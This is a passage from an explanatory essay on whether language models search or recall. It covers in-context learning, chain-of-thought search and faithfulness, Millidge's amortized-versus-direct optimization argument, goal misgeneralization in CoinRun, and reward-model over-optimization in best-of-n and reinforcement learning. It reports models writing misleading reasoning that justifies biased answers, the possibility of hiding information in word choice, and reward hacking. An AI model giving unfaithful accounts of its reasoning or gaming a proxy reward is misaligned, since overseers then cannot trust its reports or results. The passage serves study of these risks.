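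The model can also use one recalled fact to find another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changes its output to "Sacramento". A table of complete questions and answers could not be redirected this way, because it has no intermediate step to change. But neither the addition nor the question about Dallas requires the model to generate and compare candidate answers.

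### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Researchers disagree about how this *in-context learning* works. Von Oswald and co-authors interpret it as gradient descent that the network runs on the examples during the forward pass, which would make it a form of direct optimization. Others interpret it as amortized Bayesian inference, in which the model has learned during training to map examples to the best prediction.

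Linear regression shows why both readings can fit the same outputs. Suppose every prompt contains examples of a rule y = wx with some noise added, and the slope w differs from prompt to prompt. If the slopes in training follow a bell curve around zero with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the Bayesian estimate of the slope is

ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + 1).

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), this gives 8/6, or about 1.33, so the prediction for x = 3 is 4.

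Gradient descent can reach the same estimate by minimizing ½[Σ(y − wx)² + w²], where the w² term has the same effect as the bell curve. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, it produces the values 0.8, 1.12, 1.25 and so on, approaching 1.33.

A transformer has suitable parts for this procedure. After one step from zero with step size η, the prediction for a new input x is

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

A simplified attention layer can compute this sum by weighting each example's y by the product of its x and the new x. Several layers could take several steps. A network that gives the answer 4 might have done this, or it might have learned to calculate the Bayesian formula in some other way.

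Other evidence can separate the two readings. If each layer takes one step of gradient descent, a probe should find the successive guesses in successive layers, and if we change a guess in one layer, later layers should correct it. Unusual inputs can rule out particular versions of a reading. For example, a single gradient step of size 1/6 also gives 1.33 for the original examples, but if we double every number in them, the Bayesian estimate becomes 1.52 and the single step gives 5.33.

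Changing the training tasks provides another test. If the network is trained only on slopes of 1 and 2, equally often, the Bayesian estimate for the original examples rises to 1.62. The gradient descent described above would still give 1.33, because it doesn't use information about which slopes are possible.

Wurgaft, Gibson and their colleagues trained networks that memorized tasks and predicted from them, which favours the Bayesian reading. With more varied training, the networks used a general rule instead. In that case, the two readings predict the same outputs for linear regression.

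The readings are also compatible in principle, because "Bayesian" describes which answer the network gives and "gradient descent" describes a way of computing it. Training could turn Bayesian inference into a mapping that itself takes a few optimization steps. Millidge raised this possibility in 2022, citing linear regression as an early sign that a direct optimizer might form within a forward pass.

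### Search in written steps

Written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, removes the limit on the number of steps. The model writes an intermediate result, reads it on the next pass, and continues from there. It can also write that an attempt has failed and try something else.

Suppose point A leads to B and C, B leads only to a dead end at D, and C leads to the goal, E. A written depth-first search would go from A to B to D, back to B and A, and then to C and E. For each new token, the network has to check which points it has already visited and decide whether to go forward or back. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses how transformers can learn this procedure, and cites earlier proofs that a fixed number of layers is enough to carry it out.

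Each decision in such a search is still amortized. If the model tries B before C, a forward pass determined that order. Another forward pass usually evaluates whether an attempt is going well, unless the model can run a program or check its answer against exact rules. In this respect, a reasoning model is like AlphaGo Zero, whose network proposed moves and evaluated positions for its search.

AlphaGo Zero's bonus eventually pushed its search towards less likely moves, but ordinary written reasoning has no equivalent. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right approach each time it starts again, it will need about 1,000 attempts on average. It may need more if its earlier failures lead it to try similar approaches.

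Writing out the steps made Xu and colleagues' star graphs easy. Models that had failed at six steps in a single pass learned to solve paths of 20 steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. This is strong evidence that iteration helps, but weaker evidence that the models search. They learned to trace the route backward from its end, and in a star graph that route never forks, so they didn't have to choose between alternatives or recover from a wrong turn.

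Problems that require choosing between alternatives remain harder even when a model writes out its steps, as Saparov and colleagues found on larger graphs. Maar and colleagues cite several studies, the latest from 2025, that found limits in language models' written planning. Written reasoning makes search possible, but the model still has to learn to propose useful alternatives and recognize which ones work.

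### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A model can also write down steps that it didn't use. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Its features showed that it had instead used the parallel estimates and last-digit rule. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned separately how to add.

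That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning that comes first can be misleading too. Maar and colleagues describe experiments from 2023 in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. They report that newer reasoning models also do this. The model has probably settled on the answer before writing the argument in these cases. One reader of Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compared this to the rhymes, where the model picks the ending first and then writes something that leads to it.

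Whether the steps matter therefore depends on whether the model could have reached the answer without them. It can add two small numbers in one pass, so its written explanation may play no part in producing the answer. It can't follow a 20-step route in one pass, so if it succeeds after writing out the route, it almost certainly used the text to do part of the computation. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it. But Millidge raises the possibility that even then, a model could hide extra information in its choice of words.

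### Turning written reasoning into direct answers

Developers can distil written reasoning much as chess researchers distilled Stockfish's search. The model first learns to solve problems step by step, and training then gradually removes the written steps until the model has to answer immediately. If this works, the model can find the answer in a single forward pass instead of many.

Xu and colleagues tried distillation with their small transformer. When trained on final answers alone, it had learned to look only three steps ahead, but after distillation it handled six steps perfectly on graphs with two branches. The written steps had taught it a procedure it couldn't discover by itself. The method did not fully carry over to more complex graphs, which the researchers attribute to the network's limited capacity.

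Distillation doesn't necessarily replace search with recall. The compressed network could still trace the route internally, as Saparov and colleagues' network does, or it could have learned a shortcut. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

Another approach lets the model compute for longer without writing anything. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes training a model to run its internal states several steps ahead before it outputs a token. This improved results on planning problems such as Sudoku. Millidge based his argument on a fixed amount of computation per token, which such a model no longer has.

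### Where matters stand in late 2026

The best-supported view is that a language model's forward pass mostly combines stored associations and short procedures, sometimes including a few steps of planning. The clearest examples of search within a pass come from networks trained to do it. General-purpose models do much better on long routes when they can write out the steps.

It is less clear how quickly this could change. Xu and colleagues found that an enormous increase in scale added only a few steps of look-ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models planned better, though only over short distances. They suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan, because even if a model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own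 mistakes, so it may create more pressure to plan.

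## Is a policy safer if it does not search at run time?

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that systems that mostly apply what they have stored are probably easier to keep safe than systems that search. This comparison matters if a language model's forward pass mostly works the first way.

### The case for amortized systems

A planner's behaviour depends on how far it can search. With more compute it may find new plans, and its behaviour can then differ arbitrarily from its past behaviour. A year of good behaviour with little compute is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with much more. Millidge concludes that designers can control only the reward function of a direct optimizer with unlimited power, so they have to get that function right.

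An amortized system uses extra training computation to match the distribution of solutions in its data more closely. If dangerous actions have almost no probability in that distribution, a closer match makes the system safer. The main danger is then misgeneralization, in which the system gives a dangerous action more probability than the data justify. Designers can shape such a system through its data as well as its reward. Millidge also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability, because an amortized system needs a lot of data to learn anything new.

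In one of his examples, someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contain only present-day people's guesses about what such a book might say. A model that matched its data perfectly would produce another such guess, and better training would not bring it closer to the real solution.

Millidge is unsure how far this applies to future systems. He expects the most capable ones to be mostly amortized, with some direct optimization added.

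### Replies to the argument

One commenter replied that "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling", so describing a system that way doesn't make it benign. Controller A's pushes also form a distribution, in which the best push has a probability of 1. A network that perfectly matched the choices of a ruthless planner would be as dangerous as the planner, at least in the situations the data covered. The commenter thought Millidge had mistaken the limited generalization of current networks for a property of amortization itself.

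Focusing on the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Developers could train a network to copy a dataset showing exactly how a superintelligent system should act, but nobody has such a dataset. Another commenter asked whether removing unwanted behaviour from a vast dataset would be any easier than removing unwanted branches from a search.

A third commenter defended Millidge by pointing to the textbook, which shows that his claim does rule something out. Matching a particular dataset excludes behaviour that the dataset makes improbable, but it does not establish that the remaining behaviour is safe.

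The argument from data is even weaker for model-free reinforcement learning. The policy learns from its own attempts, so designers choose the reward and the environment but not the examples. Staying close to past behaviour then keeps the policy near whatever it was doing when training ended.

A trained model may also contain a direct optimizer. Millidge acknowledges in a postscript that people could then overestimate a system's safety and underestimate how widely it generalizes. The commenter who objected to "distribution modelling" thought this possibility deserved more than a postscript. Current models may do little optimizing, but developers have strong reasons to build ones that do more. Training on reward alone has already produced some internal planning in the Sokoban network.

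The search can happen outside the network. Another reply pointed out that programmers can build a direct optimizer on top of an amortized model by writing a program that repeatedly queries the model for plans and evaluations. Even if tests showed that the model never searches, we could conclude little from them about a product that uses it this way.

### A wrong goal without a planner

Training can also build the pursuit of a wrong goal into a policy. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

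Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a network without memory on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

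The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which supports the second explanation. But the network's *critic*, an output that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Those estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was visible, even though the reward was for the coin.

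In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the agent earned the same reward whether it followed colour or shape.

A third agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

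Langosco and colleagues argue that failures like these can be worse than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes. They also say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. The wrong goals are visible whether or not the networks planned internally. The experiments used small networks playing simple games, so they show that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in larger systems.

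The same experiments support Millidge's claim that data can shape a policy. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a training method that let the agent learn the right goal by practising on the altered levels, without reward on those levels.

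However, adding the right variety requires knowing what to vary. The original 100,000 levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the end, so reaching the coin also meant reaching the end.

### The same flawed objective, used in two ways

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because developers can use the same reward model for both kinds of optimization. *Best-of-n sampling* uses the reward model at run time to pick the highest-scoring of n answers, while reinforcement learning uses its scores to train the language model.

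A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its score is only a proxy for what they want. *Over-optimization* occurs when raising the proxy score further makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for both methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers that this model had labelled.

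They tracked how far optimization moved the language model from where it started. If π₀ is the original policy and π the new one, the *divergence* is

D = average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where x is the question and the average is over answers y from the new policy. If every answer that the new policy gives is twice as likely as before, D is ln 2, or about 0.69. Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of D.

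The true reward first rose with d and then fell. Different formulas fitted best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and the constants a and b also differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, so the peak is at a − 2bd = 0 for best-of-n and a − b ln d − b = 0 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | d(a − bd) | d(a − b ln d) |
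| Position of the peak | d = a/(2b) | d = e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Entire gain lost | d = a/b | d = e^(a/b) |

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls to zero when d is about 7.4. In general, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

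Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

A larger proxy slowed the decline, as did more training data. Ordinary noise in the proxy can account for much of the shortfall. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. But with this kind of noise, choosing higher-scoring answers still raises the true reward on average. The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse at high scores. For example, if the longer answers in its training data were usually better, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra words no longer help.

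### Why equal divergence isn't equal compute

For best-of-n, D depends only on n. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Choosing the best of n makes answers at position u more likely by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u over the chosen answers is −1/n, so if no two answers tie,

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, D is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84, so d is about 1.35. Doubling d would take about 4,200 answers per question. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that D grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling d takes only about twice as many steps.

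The two methods also use computation at different times. If reinforcement learning takes as much computation as writing 15 million answers, it and best-of-16 will have used the same total computation after a million questions, not counting the computation used for scoring.

The quantity d also does not measure how much a system has optimized. Training a model to end every answer with the same harmless phrase could increase d without changing the proxy reward or the true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using divergence to compare methods. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more similar. Reinforcement learning at first had less true reward for the same proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak.

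Best-of-n searches at run time, but in one respect it stays closer to the original model's behaviour than reinforcement learning does. It can return only answers that the original model writes, and it can't make any answer more than n times as likely, because the answer has to appear among the n attempts. If one answer in a million is dangerous, best-of-16 returns a dangerous answer at most 16 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Millidge contrasted amortized models with planners that explore every possible action, whereas best-of-n draws its candidates from an amortized model. His point about computation still applies, since the limit rises with n.

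Removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the rise and fall in quality for these methods.

### Recent results on searching too hard

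A small flaw in the proxy can do a lot of damage in best-of-n, because the search seeks out the highest scores. Suppose an answer's true reward equals its position u in the proxy's ranking, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The expected true reward is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

One answer gives 0.45 and the best of four gives 0.62, but the best of 16 gives only 0.39. With 16 answers, there is a 56% chance that at least one falls in the worthless 5%, in which case the search will choose one of them.

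Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions the true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, developers can look for the best n and stop there.

They can also keep n fixed and choose less greedily, returning an answer with score s with probability proportional to e^(λs). When λ is zero, the choice is random, and when λ is very large, the method is ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested both remedies with proxies trained on the labels of a larger reward model, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where over-optimization occurred, a well-chosen n or λ avoided the decline without retraining any model. Their algorithm for choosing n or λ needs true scores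 for a sample of answers. An ordinary search over settings can also find good values.

How much search is safe depends on the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answer school maths problems 8,192 times each. When a weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose the answer, accuracy was 5.6% lower than without selection. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, it was 13.1% higher.

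Huang and colleagues designed another selection method that doesn't favor high scores more strongly as the number of attempts grows. It accepts an answer with a probability that depends on how far the score is above a threshold, and a separate setting limits how much more likely any answer can become. With the weak reward model, this method raised accuracy by 0.9%, which is hard to distinguish from no effect but much better than a 5.6% loss. With the better reward model, it raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n. Many of the other differences between the two methods were not statistically significant, and the researchers reported results for the best value of the setting. They also proved that once there are enough attempts, adding more can't push performance below a guaranteed level.

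The number of human comparisons sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula in which the largest possible gain grows roughly with

√min(ln M, D),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the quality of any others. If the answers' true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 2M is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. More optimization can't find a better answer reliably, because nothing in the data identifies one.

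This bound applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, whether it optimizes in training or at run time. It also implies that the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They searched among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward grew about as predicted. But for the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They found the same pattern with an idealized version of reinforcement learning but did not train a policy.

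### What changes when a system doesn't search

A policy that doesn't search at run time can still be unsafe. It can pursue the wrong goal, and training can over-optimize a flawed reward just as a search can. But whether a system searches affects how people can inspect, correct and test it.

In best-of-n, the reward model is a separate component used in every decision. An auditor can use it to score any answer, including ones the system rejected, and see why the system chose a different one. After reinforcement learning, a saved copy of the reward model shows only what training rewarded, which may not be what the policy pursues. In CoinRun, an auditor could not have predicted from the reward or the critic that the agent would run through the wall.

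However, people may not understand an objective even when they have access to it. A reward model with billions of parameters is far harder to read than Controller A's cost function, and KataGo's search relied on a value network with a serious fault that researchers discovered only when they trained an adversary to find it.

Developers can change a best-of-n system's choices from the next question onward by replacing the reward model. They can also reduce n if answers get worse. Changing a policy's goal usually requires more training, unless the goal is one of its inputs, as in a language model that follows instructions. But anyone who gains control of an easily corrected system can give it a harmful objective just as quickly as developers can correct it.

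A system that searches can behave differently when it gets more computation, even if its parameters stay the same. Safety tests in which it chooses among 16 answers per question may be a poor guide to how it behaves with 8,192. A fixed policy that answers in a set number of steps doesn't have this problem, so testers need to vary only its inputs. This is the strongest part of Millidge's case, but it applies less to models that can write longer reasoning when given more time. Developers can also limit how far a search departs from the original policy, as Huang and colleagues did, so that extra computation doesn't keep intensifying the optimization.
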